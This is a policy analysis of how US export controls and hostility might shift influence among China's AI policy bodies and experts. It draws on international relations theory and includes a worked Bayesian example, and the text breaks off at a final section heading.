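# How US hostility affects who shapes AI policy inside the Chinese government

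## Who makes AI policy in China, and what Xi means by national security

The Communist Party's top leaders and the Party commissions beneath them make China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), together with a handful of ministries and agencies that write the plans and rules. Over the past decade the United States has put growing pressure on Chinese technology by restricting sales of advanced chips, blacklisting Chinese companies and treating China in official statements as its main rival. Critics of these measures often argue that US hostility shifts influence in Beijing towards the security agencies and the advocates of self-reliance, which means replacing foreign technology with Chinese technology. According to this argument, known here as the hardening claim, influence shifts away from the scientists and officials who favour risk cooperation, which means working with other countries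 on dangers from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or misuse for cyberattacks and weapons.

Testing the claim requires knowing which Chinese bodies hold power over AI and what each would gain from a larger role. It also requires knowing what Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012, considered a national security matter before most of the American measures existed.

### The commissions and the ministries

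China's government answers to the Communist Party. The government consists of the State Council, a cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang, and its ministries. In the Party, power runs from Xi through the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee and the larger Politburo to a set of commissions. Each commission brings senior leaders together to work on one subject and has an office, often inside a ministry, that handles its daily work.

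After Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, Matt Sheehan mapped the place of AI in this structure in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, says real power lies with the Party. But almost all the binding rules on AI come from the ministries and agencies lower down. The leaders above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with the details. The State Council issued the big development plans, such as the New Generation AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars among these bodies and that parts of his map are informed speculation. In the table below, the entries for the police and intelligence ministries come from Asia Society's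 *Security*, a profile from July 2024, so some office-holders may have changed since.

| Body | What it controls in AI policy | Senior leader above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Binding AI rules, registration and testing of models, online content | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chair of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordination among ministries, computing infrastructure, the AI+ plan | He Lifeng, vice premier and former NDRC head; Ding Xuexiang, executive vice premier |
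| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy, large national projects | Ding Xuexiang, chair of the Central Science and Technology Commission |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards, the chip industry | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence and counter-intelligence, tests for cyber vulnerabilities | Chen Wenqing, secretary of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission |
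| Ministry of Public Security | Police enforcement of AI and cybersecurity rules | Chen Wenqing |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy | Wang Yi, foreign minister and head of the office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls, trade | He Lifeng, who leads on economic issues with the United States |

The CAC began in 2014 as China's internet censor and has taken on more with each new online technology. It led the regulations on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic images and video (2022) and generative AI (2023). All three require developers to file their algorithms in a state registry and complete a security self-assessment. Sheehan finds that for most of that time the CAC was concerned with "content security", meaning whether AI would upset existing controls on speech. The agency can also badly damage a company. In mid-2021 it declared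 that the ride-hailing firm DiDi, newly listed in New York, should have undergone a cybersecurity review. It blocked DiDi's app and suspended new registrations while it investigated, and DiDi eventually left the exchange. Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), which recounts the episode, adds that a fund under CAC control owns small stakes in ByteDance and Weibo. Almost any danger from AI, political or technical, gives the CAC more to regulate.

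The NDRC is China's economic planning agency. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it had little to do with AI beyond building computing capacity. American companies' lead then alarmed Chinese leaders, who had just spent two years disciplining their own technology firms. According to Sheehan, they gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy among the ministries but never announced it. How the coordination works, and how well, remains unclear. One visible sign of it is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023. The NDRC also gained authority over data at the CAC's expense. The National Data Administration, created under the NDRC in the 2023 government reorganisation, promotes the economic use of data, which the CAC had mainly policed. Its first director was a former deputy head of the CAC, an appointment Sheehan suspects was a political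 compromise. A larger role gives the NDRC money to distribute and projects to approve.

MIIT and MOST benefit most directly from the push for self-reliance. MIIT houses the office of the leading group for the chip industry and, with the Ministry of Finance, manages a state chip investment fund that Asia Society puts at roughly $45 billion. MOST was probably the lead author of the 2017 AI plan. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, where part of its job is to plan how China can break through "chokepoint" technologies, which foreigners can withhold. Each new American restriction gives the two ministries more to replace, which strengthens their case for funds. They also compete. MOST led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of AI research, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025.

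The Central National Security Commission, which Xi founded in November 2013 and chairs, is the highest security body. Cai Qi runs the office that handles its daily work and also oversees the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Below the security commission, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission oversees police, courts and intelligence. The Ministry of Public Security enforces a cybersecurity standard that nearly every company in China must meet, and its local forces give it influence over technology regulation that the CAC lacks. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign espionage, counter-intelligence and the policing of dissent.

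The Ministry of State Security in particular has risen under Xi. Reforms gave it direct control over its local bureaus and left it freer to press "a security-first agenda" on other agencies, according to Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical*, which expects it to remain a durable interest group. The journal *China Leadership Monitor* notes that the main security posts are held by people who are close to Xi or have key roles in carrying out his security policy, and that security experience increasingly helps officials reach the top. The ministry has a small formal role in AI, helping to test for cyber vulnerabilities. But its minister, Chen Yixin, discussed AI in a long essay on national security in April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The ministry stands to gain whenever leaders come to see a laboratory, a researcher or a foreign model as a counter-intelligence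 matter.

The foreign and commerce ministries both deal with other countries, but their interests differ. The Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy within the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and its head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. International talks give the department its work. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, so its role grows when Beijing responds to a trade conflict with its own restrictions. According to Sheehan, the people in China's AI policy bodies who are best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while those with power often have no experience of such talks or don't want them.

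### Outside experts and how their advice travels

Much of the Chinese case for cooperating on AI risk comes from people who do not run a ministry. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, has chaired the expert committee on AI governance attached to MOST. Zeng Yi works on AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador in London, now writes and speaks on AI and international security.

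None of them can issue a rule. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the route from idea to regulation as a "policy funnel". Ideas come from Party ideology, social problems and debate abroad. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over them, and the CAC or a ministry turns a few into binding text. The rules on recommendation algorithms followed this route. They began with the Party's anger at news apps whose feeds it did not control. While officials were drafting the rules, academics and journalists documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous work, and the final text included protections for those workers. Tencent had a smaller influence. It popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and the CAC used the new term in the title of its deepfake regulation.

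MOST's expert committee also contributed ideas to policy, from a position closer to the government. It published principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, including that humans should keep control over AI systems. Some of its language later appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the government's main proposal to other countries. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University writes that experts advising the government usually study what a new technology does, identify its benefits and risks, and recommend a policy that fits the leadership's existing goals. In all these cases, outsiders shaped the content of a policy that the authorities had already decided to make, but did not overturn a priority of the leadership.

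How freely the experts speak depends on the subject. Intellectuals have considerable leeway where top leaders have not settled on a view, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, though a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Experts have had this leeway on extreme risk from AI, but they do not have it on surveillance. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned that a planned national cyber identity system would extend state control over citizens, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

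Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to "an internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs" who built an organization that could join foreign discussions of frontier risk and still fit Chinese politics. Their contacts abroad were useful because officials wanted to take part in those discussions. The same contacts could hurt these experts if officials came to see such ties mainly as an opening for foreign influence or espionage. The hardening claim, applied to individuals, is that American pressure causes this change of view.

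### The overall national security concept

Xi set out his doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. It is usually called the overall national security concept in English, though official translators prefer "holistic". *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), the English version of the speech's main points, lists eleven kinds of security: political, homeland, military, economic, cultural, social, scientific and technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. Xi called the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the foundation.

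The list has since grown to twenty, with the addition of finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, data and artificial intelligence. In May 2025 the government issued its first full public account of the doctrine, a bilingual white paper, Foreign Languages Press' *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025). The government reserves the right to adjust the list again, and denies that such a long list amounts to "over-securitization", the habit of treating everything as a security matter.

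In the white paper, political security specifically means the Party's hold on power and the survival of the socialist system. The government calls it the "lifeline" of national security and instructs officials to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. A foreign safety researcher would find the resulting ranking of AI risks odd. A chatbot that answers freely about the Tiananmen crackdown is a direct threat to political security, the highest category. A model that escapes human control ranks lower, under science or emerging technology, until someone persuades the leadership that it also endangers stability.

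The other half of the doctrine pairs development with security. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. The white paper compares the two to the wings of a bird and the wheels of a cart. Its Chinese text calls the lack of development the greatest insecurity, while the English version says more mildly that "stagnation leads to insecurity". Officials can quote this formula to argue for either faster spending on AI or stricter control. The government puts AI on both sides, listing it with high-end chips and industrial software in a passage on self-reliance, and with networks and data in a passage on risks that call for supervision.

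The dates suggest that American pressure did not produce this doctrine, because its institutions were created in 2013 and 2014, years before the American measures against Chinese chips and AI. Tai Ming Cheung (2020), in *The Chinese National Security State Emerges from the Shadows to Center Stage*, found no single shock behind the turn to security. At the start of the 2010s, economic agencies dominated policy, and the outgoing leader, Hu Jintao, judged the international balance favourable. China's circumstances had not sharply worsened when Xi took over, but he saw them differently. He feared a Soviet-style collapse, the spread of Western ideas at home and, perhaps most urgently, a plot against his own succession, in which he implicated senior civilian and military figures, including the former head of domestic security. Cheung also records a belief among Party leaders that the West wanted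 regime change, so foreign threats were still part of their thinking.

American pressure did add new content to the doctrine. According to Asia Society, concern with self-reliance sharpened in Xi's second term, from 2017, after US tariffs, sanctions and export controls had multiplied. In 2015 the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set targets for global market share. The Five-Year Plan of March 2021 aimed instead to close weak spots that a foreign government could exploit. By 2025 the government was describing the right to development as one of its red lines and condemning "technology wars" and the abuse of export controls. The Chinese version of the white paper from Foreign Languages Press concedes that other countries still have a hold over some of China's key core technologies. The official English version omits that sentence.

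### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". A translator's note to TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a draft standard from China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, warns that either translation is possible throughout. One heading in the white paper uses *anquan* once to cover networks, data and artificial intelligence, and the official translators rendered it as "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security".

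Because of this ambiguity, a call from the leadership for stronger *anquan* in AI can justify different policies. A scientist in Yao's position can take it as support for testing whether models deceive their operators or resist being switched off. The CAC can take it as an order to check models' answers for forbidden political content, and an MSS officer can take it as grounds to restrict what Chinese researchers tell foreigners. All three readings fit the instruction, but the MSS officer's would cut the foreign contact that benefits the scientist's programme. Likewise, an expert who persuades the Politburo that advanced AI is dangerous cannot control which agency gets the mandate to deal with the danger.

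Foreign readers disagree about what the word now covers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports Sheehan's argument that the official term has begun to include international concerns about existential risk, and a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". The paper advises caution and gives, as an example of "imagined convergence", a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024.

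Two months after that article, bodies under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which now guides new technical standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the framework about loss of control and abuse of openly available models. This is good evidence that *anquan* covers more than censorship, but not that censorship has shrunk, since the same regulator still tests models for political content before release.

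### Do factions exist at all?

The hardening claim holds only if Chinese officials compete over policy and outside events can help some of them win. Specialists disagree about how true this is.

One school of thought, dating to 1980s research on "fragmented authoritarianism", sees Chinese policy as the product of bargaining among ministries, provinces and state companies. Jinghan Zeng (2020) applied it to AI in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. Zeng disputed foreign analysts' reading of the 2017 plan as a grand design handed down from Beijing, citing figures from the Chinese firm Yiou that showed 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans of their own by the end of 2016. Several provinces later relabelled old projects as responses to the national plan to collect central money. In Zeng's account, the main actors wanted growth and funds, and geopolitics was "largely irrelevant"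 to them. The count is persuasive about industrial policy in those years, but it leaves out the central agencies and predates both ChatGPT and the strictest chip controls.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) describes a centralised system. Experts may advise and citizens may complain about scams or lost jobs, but neither group puts independent pressure on the state, and company founders have learned to leave the large questions to it. Wang expects Beijing to enter negotiations with a more unified position than Washington. She provides strong evidence that society is weak against the state, but less about relations inside the state, where agencies could disagree sharply without outsiders knowing.

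Some accounts fall in between. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* describes a "flexible authoritarianism" in which the centre sets goals and agencies pursue them as they see fit within unwritten limits. Adam Bartley's *China's AI Development Trajectory* (2025) proposes a hybrid in which bargaining continues where growth is the aim, but the Party takes direct control of technologies it considers strategic, such as chips and AI. Bartley adds that American export bans pushed AI from bargaining into direct control, which is close to the hardening claim. The dates he gives only partly support this. The two planning documents he cites for the new central coordination date from July 2021 and August 2022, after the first American measures against Huawei but before the broad chip controls of October 2022. He also reports that Xi scolded local governments in July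 2025 for duplicated and wasteful investment, which is a domestic reason to centralise.

The generative AI rules of 2023 show how hard it is to choose between these accounts. In April, the CAC alone published a draft that required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a test no chatbot could reliably pass. The final rules, published a few months later, were far less restrictive, and by then the NDRC had begun to sign key regulations as the second-listed agency. The development agencies may have defeated the censors, as the bargaining account suggests, or leaders may have changed their minds after ChatGPT and told the CAC to comply, as the central-rule account suggests. Sheehan's account of the NDRC's new role, in which the top leadership reassigned the job, fits either reading because nobody outside knows who argued for the change.

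How American pressure could affect AI policy in China depends on who makes it. If agencies bargain over policy, a new US restriction gives one of them a better argument and may change a close decision. If Xi decides and the agencies obey, the restriction can affect policy only by influencing his judgement, and an agency's gain reflects his choice rather than its own strength. In both cases, researchers can establish which bodies gained from public records of mandates, budgets, signatures and promotions, even where the reason stays hidden.

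Sorting the actors into security agencies, development agencies and advocates of risk cooperation is therefore an analyst's simplification. No Chinese document divides them this way, and several bodies and people belong in more than one group. MOST plans how China will end its dependence on technology that foreign countries can cut off, and it also sent a vice minister to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. CnAISDA, the experts' association, is reportedly under the NDRC. Ding Xuexiang oversees the drive for self-reliance in science, and he also warned at Davos in early 2025 about unrestrained AI competition. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) listed that speech first in its news for the quarter.

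The CAC is the hardest agency to classify. It acts as a security agency when it censors, but the technical bodies under it are also among the main Chinese organizations writing standards on loss of control. It has close ties to the top leadership but little experience of discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials. A larger role for the CAC supports the hardening claim if it expands political control of content. If the CAC instead expands testing for extreme risks, it may give foreign safety researchers a counterpart with real authority.

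## How one country's hostility can change who wins arguments inside another

Political scientists had a theory for this kind of claim long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1959 the American scholar Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images". The first puts the cause in people, either a leader such as Napoleon or human nature in general. The second puts it in how states are organized internally, as when Lenin traced imperialism to capitalist countries' need for new markets. The third puts it in the international system, where no authority has power over governments and each must be ready to defend itself.

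Second-image explanations trace international events to domestic politics. In *The second image reversed*, Gourevitch (1978) asked instead how war and trade between countries shape politics inside them. One of his examples is the long fall in world prices from 1873 to 1896. Cheap foreign grain drove people off the land in Britain and weakened the aristocracy. German landowners and industrialists faced the same fall in prices, but they obtained high tariffs, kept their position and steadied Bismarck's new empire.

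His military example is an old contrast between England and Prussia. The Channel protected England, so it could rely on a navy, which is hard to use against one's own people. Prussia lay on an open plain. In the seventeenth century its ruler persuaded the representative assemblies to accept a standing army that had its own revenue and was free of their oversight. The army and the Crown then had far more influence than they would have had in a safer country.

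Danger abroad also tends to strengthen whoever holds central power, because defence requires speed and secrecy, which assemblies cannot provide. American isolationists opposed "foreign entanglements" partly because they expected such commitments to make the president too powerful. In China, American hostility might likewise move decisions up to Xi and the Party commissions without favouring any agency below them, a possibility the hardening claim leaves out.

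Gourevitch thought that a government under outside pressure has some choice of response unless a foreign army occupies the country. Prussia and Poland sold into the same markets and had similarly exposed borders, yet Prussia built a military monarchy while Poland did not, and Poland's neighbours divided it among themselves. Gourevitch argued that explaining the difference requires studying the struggle inside each country over how to respond. Likewise, an American export control cannot explain on its own why Beijing answers with tighter rules for researchers rather than a concession.

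Some issues are more open to such a struggle than others. *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021) explains China's behaviour abroad with two domestic variables. "Centrality" is roughly how much an issue matters to the Party's hold on power, and "heterogeneity" is roughly how divided domestic interests are over it. By this reasoning, American pressure should have little effect on online censorship, which is central to the Party's power and on which domestic interests are largely agreed. It could have more effect on policy on extreme AI risk, where the leadership has left experts room to disagree.

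### Spirals, deterrence and changes in who holds power

Gourevitch showed that foreign pressure can reorder domestic politics, but he did not show whether it makes a rival government easier or harder to deal with. Most work on that question starts from Robert Jervis's work on the "security dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

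Two years earlier, Jervis (1976) had described how such fears reinforce each other. His work contains two opposed accounts of how conflicts start, now known as the spiral model and the deterrence model. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* defines both.

In the spiral model, a government punishes a rival because it believes this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first government concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two countries with minor differences can end up close to war. In the deterrence model, the trouble starts when a government makes a concession to a rival. The rival believes that its threats produced the concession, so it makes new demands backed by new threats. When the government finally stands firm, the rival may not take the warning seriously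 and may go too far.

The spiral model therefore recommends conciliation, and the deterrence model recommends firmness. According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, when it makes demands it knows are illegitimate, or when it is strong enough to think that its threats worked. They are also dangerous when they put the rival in a better position to demand more. Supporters of chip controls can cite this last condition, since every advanced chip sold to China adds to the computing power available there for training models.

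Governments in a spiral often fail to notice it. They tend to believe that circumstances forced them to take harsh measures, and they assume the rival knows this, so the rival's anger looks like malice. An American official who considers the chip controls a narrow security measure could easily misread the Chinese response this way.

Both models treat the rival much like one person learning from experience. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, added a second process. A country's leaders can learn from a rival's military policy and change their beliefs, but that policy can also shift the domestic balance of power so that people who already held different beliefs take charge. The country's own policy then changes even if nobody changes their mind. The hardening claim depends mainly on this second process.

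Glaser also described a kind of state that neither model covers, the "insecure greedy" state, which wants to expand and also fears attack. The rival in the spiral model is afraid but doesn't want to expand, while the rival in the deterrence model wants to expand and feels safe. Firmness toward a state with both motives discourages it from expanding but makes it more afraid. If China seeks dominance in Asia and also fears American containment, it is a state of this kind, and both pressure and conciliation are likely to have some bad effects.

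Glaser noted that a country should sometimes compete even though competition worsens the rival's politics, because the military benefit outweighs the political harm. By the same reasoning, export controls could be justified even if the hardening claim is correct, provided they slowed Chinese military uses of AI enough.

### From a hostile act to a shift of power

Suppose Washington bans the sale of an important component to Chinese companies. Officials in Beijing who predicted the ban gain credibility, and those who called American suppliers reliable lose it. The effect can spread to subjects the ban provides no evidence about. For example, an official who predicted the ban may be taken more seriously when warning that a foreign safety institute is a cover for spies.

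Moderates can reply that Washington was reacting to something China did first. Glaser doubted that moderates could sustain this argument for long unless the other country soon reciprocated restraint. Making the argument in Beijing is also personally risky, because it blames a policy that Xi approved.

The ban also gives MIIT, MOST and the NDRC a programme to make the component at home, with staff and funds. The programme's managers, and the firms that depend on its subsidies, have reason to argue that the threat remains. Jervis similarly argued that where a military-industrial complex wants arms for its own reasons, even countries content with the status quo find it hard to cooperate. But this channel strengthens the development agencies and the advocates of self-reliance much more than the MSS, so evidence of growing chip budgets supports only part of the hardening claim.

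A hostile act can also make advocates of contact look disloyal. Gourevitch gives two examples from the Cold War. Americans used the rivalry with Moscow in the late 1940s and early 1950s to justify purges of leftists from unions, universities, government and business, and Soviet authorities later used it against dissidents. A few cases can be enough to discourage contact. For example, a scientist who hears that the Ministry of State Security has questioned a colleague about a foreign trip may decline the next invitation. Leaders then hear fewer arguments for cooperation, even though they never rejected any.

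Some rulers want an enemy and will find one whatever the other side does. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argued that Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression and his absolute power, so a friendlier world would have been a problem for him. To the extent that Chinese security agencies think the same way, American restraint would not make them want evidence of hostility any less, but it would give them less evidence to show the leadership.

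Finally, if Washington cancels a dialogue, refuses visas or discourages American laboratories from meeting Chinese ones, the Chinese officials who argued for those meetings have no results to show their superiors. The foreign ministry's arms control department loses part of its work, and CnAISDA loses foreign partners. Negotiations can have the opposite effect. Glaser cites Jack Snyder, a scholar of Soviet reform, who suggested that arms talks could help civilians gain a larger role in Soviet defence policy.

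These channels work at different speeds. A cancelled meeting removes a partner immediately, while a ministry that gains importance may not get more money until the next budget or Five-Year Plan. Public anger at the United States may be another channel, and researchers have tested it with survey experiments in China. Its effect on AI policy is harder to trace because the Party controls so much of the public debate.

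### How pressure could help the moderates

Confrontation also causes problems, and the officials who must deal with them can use them to argue for compromise. Jervis expected the security dilemma to weaken when building up arms would mean neglecting urgent needs at home. In China, officials responsible for growth, or AI companies that cannot get enough chips, might tell the leadership that a calmer relationship with Washington would bring better hardware and more investment.

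The argument works only if Chinese leaders believe that compromise would bring relief. If they expect Washington to keep its controls whatever China does, the shortage helps the advocates of self-reliance, because it becomes a reason to replace American chips as quickly as possible. Much of the disagreement over the hardening claim is about whether Beijing believes compromise would work. Supporters of pressure assume that Beijing sees a way to end it, while critics assume that Beijing regards it as permanent.

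A relaxation of US policy can also help hardliners. The deterrence model implies that when the US makes a concession after Chinese threats or countermeasures, hardliners in Beijing can claim that toughness worked, which strengthens their case for toughness in the next dispute. When the concession follows a negotiated exchange, the negotiators get the credit. How a relaxation comes about may therefore matter as much as how large it is.

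Fear of a shared disaster can also produce restraint. Jervis observed that the fear of nuclear war raised tension during the Cold War but also held both sides back. In the Cuban missile crisis, neither leader pressed as hard as he might have. President John F. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which in retrospect was probably unnecessary, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could probably have obtained more, such as a public promise. A tense rivalry over AI could likewise make both governments more eager to guard against accidents. But Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, whereas officials still disagree about how dangerous a loss of control over AI would be.

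### A worked example

How much a hostile act changes a leader's beliefs depends on what that leader believed before. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

A Chinese leader thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington wants containment, meaning to hold China back in general. Otherwise, Washington has narrower aims, such as keeping certain chips from the Chinese military. The leader puts the chance of a new export control this year at 80% if Washington wants containment and 40% if its aims are narrower. Washington then imposes the control.

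Out of 100 situations like this one, Washington would want containment in 50 and would impose the control in 40 of those. In the other 50, it would have narrower aims and would impose the control in 20. Washington would therefore want containment in 40 of the 60 situations with a new control. When the leader sees a new control, their estimate of the chance that Washington wants containment should rise from 50% to 67%.

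A more suspicious leader starts out 90% sure that the other country is pursuing containment. Out of 100 situations, 90 now involve containment, and 72 of those lead to controls, as do 4 of the other 10. Containment accounts for 72 of the 76 cases with controls, so this leader's belief rises only to about 95%.

Now suppose that Washington relaxes its rules whenever it does not tighten them. It then has a 20% chance of relaxing them if it wants containment and a 60% chance if it does not. For the leader who starts at 50%, every 100 cases include 10 relaxations under containment and 30 under narrower aims, so a relaxation lowers belief in containment to 10 out of 40, or 25%. For the leader who starts at 90%, the corresponding numbers are 18 and 6, so belief falls to 18 out of 24, or 75%.

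| Belief in containment at the start | After a new control | After a relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 75% |

By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. A control doubles the odds of containment, because 80% is twice 40%, and a relaxation cuts them to a third, because 20% is a third of 60%. The suspicious leader starts at odds of 9 to 1 and moves to 18 to 1 after a control or 3 to 1 after a relaxation.

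Hostility changes leaders' views little once they expect it. The control moved the undecided leader by 17 percentage points and the suspicious one by 5, while a relaxation moved the suspicious leader by 15. Each repeated control also has less effect than the one before. Four in a row would take the undecided leader from 50% to 67%, then 80%, 89% and 94%. If the early American measures against Huawei had already convinced Chinese leaders, later and harsher ones would have done little to change their views.

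A change in belief matters only when it changes a decision. Suppose each leader will put scientists' foreign contacts under the MSS once their belief in containment passes 60%. A single control pushes the undecided leader above 60%. The suspicious leader is already above it and would remain so, at 75%, after one relaxation. A second relaxation, if equally informative, would lower this leader's belief to 50%.

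The relaxation in the example is strong evidence against hostility because a hostile Washington would seldom relax. But a leader who suspects that Washington wants to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips might think a hostile Washington would relax half the time. With the other figures unchanged, the same relaxation would then lower the leader's belief that Washington is hostile only from 90% to 88%.

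The arithmetic is also limited to what people believe. An export control that everyone expected still cuts off supplies, so it can bring money and authority to the agencies that have to replace those supplies.

### Signs of a shift in power

Each of the public traces from which outsiders infer influence in Beijing can mislead.

| Sign | Change that would fit the hardening claim | Reason for caution |
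|---|---|---|
| Order of signatures on rules | A security agency signs for the first time or moves up the list | The order may follow protocol or show who drafted the text |
| New mandates | Leaders give a security agency a task that a ministry or expert body used to perform | The agency may lack the staff or money to carry it out |
| Appointments | Officials with security careers take posts in AI policy | Retirements and Party congresses force changes anyway |
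| Budgets | Spending on chip replacement or counter-intelligence grows while joint research shrinks | The government keeps much security spending secret |
| Members of delegations | Security officials take the places of scientists and diplomats at talks | The agenda affects who attends |
| Travel rules | Researchers need new permission to go abroad or must report foreign contacts | A new rule may only write down an old practice |

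The evidence is much stronger when several signs move together soon after an American measure, in the field it affected, than when only one does. Signs in the opposite direction count against the claim, for example if Chinese scientists keep travelling and CnAISDA gains staff in the months after a new control.

Gourevitch argued that before crediting a country's institutions for a policy, one should ask what policy the country's position in the world would lead anyone to expect. If the actual policy matches that expectation, an institutional explanation adds little. Almost any large country that lost access to advanced chips would try to make its own, so a bigger Chinese chip programme is weak evidence that one group in Beijing defeated another. Restrictions on safety researchers are more informative, because a chip shortage gives a government no obvious reason to impose them.

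He also asked who had defined the options, who supported the chosen one and who could have blocked it. Chinese records rarely contain this information, so analysts rely heavily on details such as the order of signatures.

### Rival explanations

Even a well-documented shift in power may have had some other cause. Gourevitch discussed the United States after the Second World War, when Congress lost power over trade to the presidency and the country moved from protection to free trade. Some scholars concluded that the institutional change had caused the policy change. He suspected that something else had caused both, since many American interests were turning towards free trade anyway and Congress might well have followed them.

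A Chinese agency may have planned its expansion before Washington acted, because Chinese ministries work from plans that run for five years or longer. The dates of documents are therefore important evidence. If a programme appears in a plan older than the American measure, the measure did not create it, although it may have expanded the programme or sped it up.

Economic conditions can also shift influence. Slow growth may make the leadership rely more on its planners or seek better relations with foreign investors. Wasteful spending by local governments, which Xi criticised in 2025, gives the leadership a reason to centralise regardless of what Washington does.

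New technology can make the effects of US hostility hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the US chip controls of October 2022, so almost any change in Chinese AI policy in the following year could be a response to the controls, to ChatGPT or to both.

Xi may also have wanted a change regardless of foreign pressure, just as he wanted a stronger security apparatus in 2013 and 2014. *Saudi Arabia's costly war in Yemen* makes a similar distinction: regional conditions allowed the Saudi government to overreact to a threat, but its leaders' worldview and domestic politics pushed it to do so. In China, too, American pressure may set the range of likely responses, while Xi's outlook determines which one the government chooses.

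Comparisons can help to separate these causes. American technology controls hardly affect online speech, so if the security agencies gain as much power there as they do over AI research, the cause is probably domestic. If the agencies also kept gaining power in periods when Washington relaxed its rules, current hostility is unlikely to be the main reason, though agencies that grew in a hostile period may keep growing on their own. Gourevitch's ideal test was to compare two countries in the same situation with different institutions, but he admitted that such a pair rarely exists, and there is also no country that resembles China but faces no American pressure.

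### Why a change of mind and a change of power look alike

Suppose Beijing moves approval of scientists' foreign travel from universities to the MSS. The published rule would be the same under two different explanations. Xi may have become convinced that American agencies recruit spies at conferences and ordered the ministry to deal with it. Or the ministry may have been asking for this power for years and finally outmanoeuvred MOST, while Xi's opinion stayed the same.

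Glaser faced this difficulty in explaining why the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations turned towards cooperation with Moscow. He wrote that both had probably learned that cooperation was preferable. But even if they had learned nothing, shifts in American public opinion would have weakened the case for competition and helped the moderates. The two processes pushed American policy in the same direction at the same time.

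In China, a change in the leader's beliefs is even harder to separate from a shift of power between agencies, because Xi assigns the agencies' mandates himself. When his beliefs change, he promotes people who agree with him, and they then decide which reports he sees. A shift of power is more likely if new appointments come before the policy change. A change in Xi's beliefs is more likely if policy changes in many fields, because an agency that has won an argument can change only what it controls.

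Scholars of the Cold War could search archives for evidence of what leaders had thought. Jervis did so, and warned that behaviour alone seldom reveals motives, since fear of loss and hope of gain can lead to the same hostile acts. No comparable archive is open for Xi's decisions on AI.

The distinction still matters if Washington wants to undo the damage. A leader who has come to fear containment may respond to a few convincing acts of US restraint. But an agency that has gained staff and legal powers will try to keep them after the leader's fears ease. Restraint would then take much longer to work, unless it also gave the agency's rivals in Beijing something of their own to run, such as a regular dialogue with the Americans.

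## Evidence from outside AI: Soviet reform and Chinese public opinion

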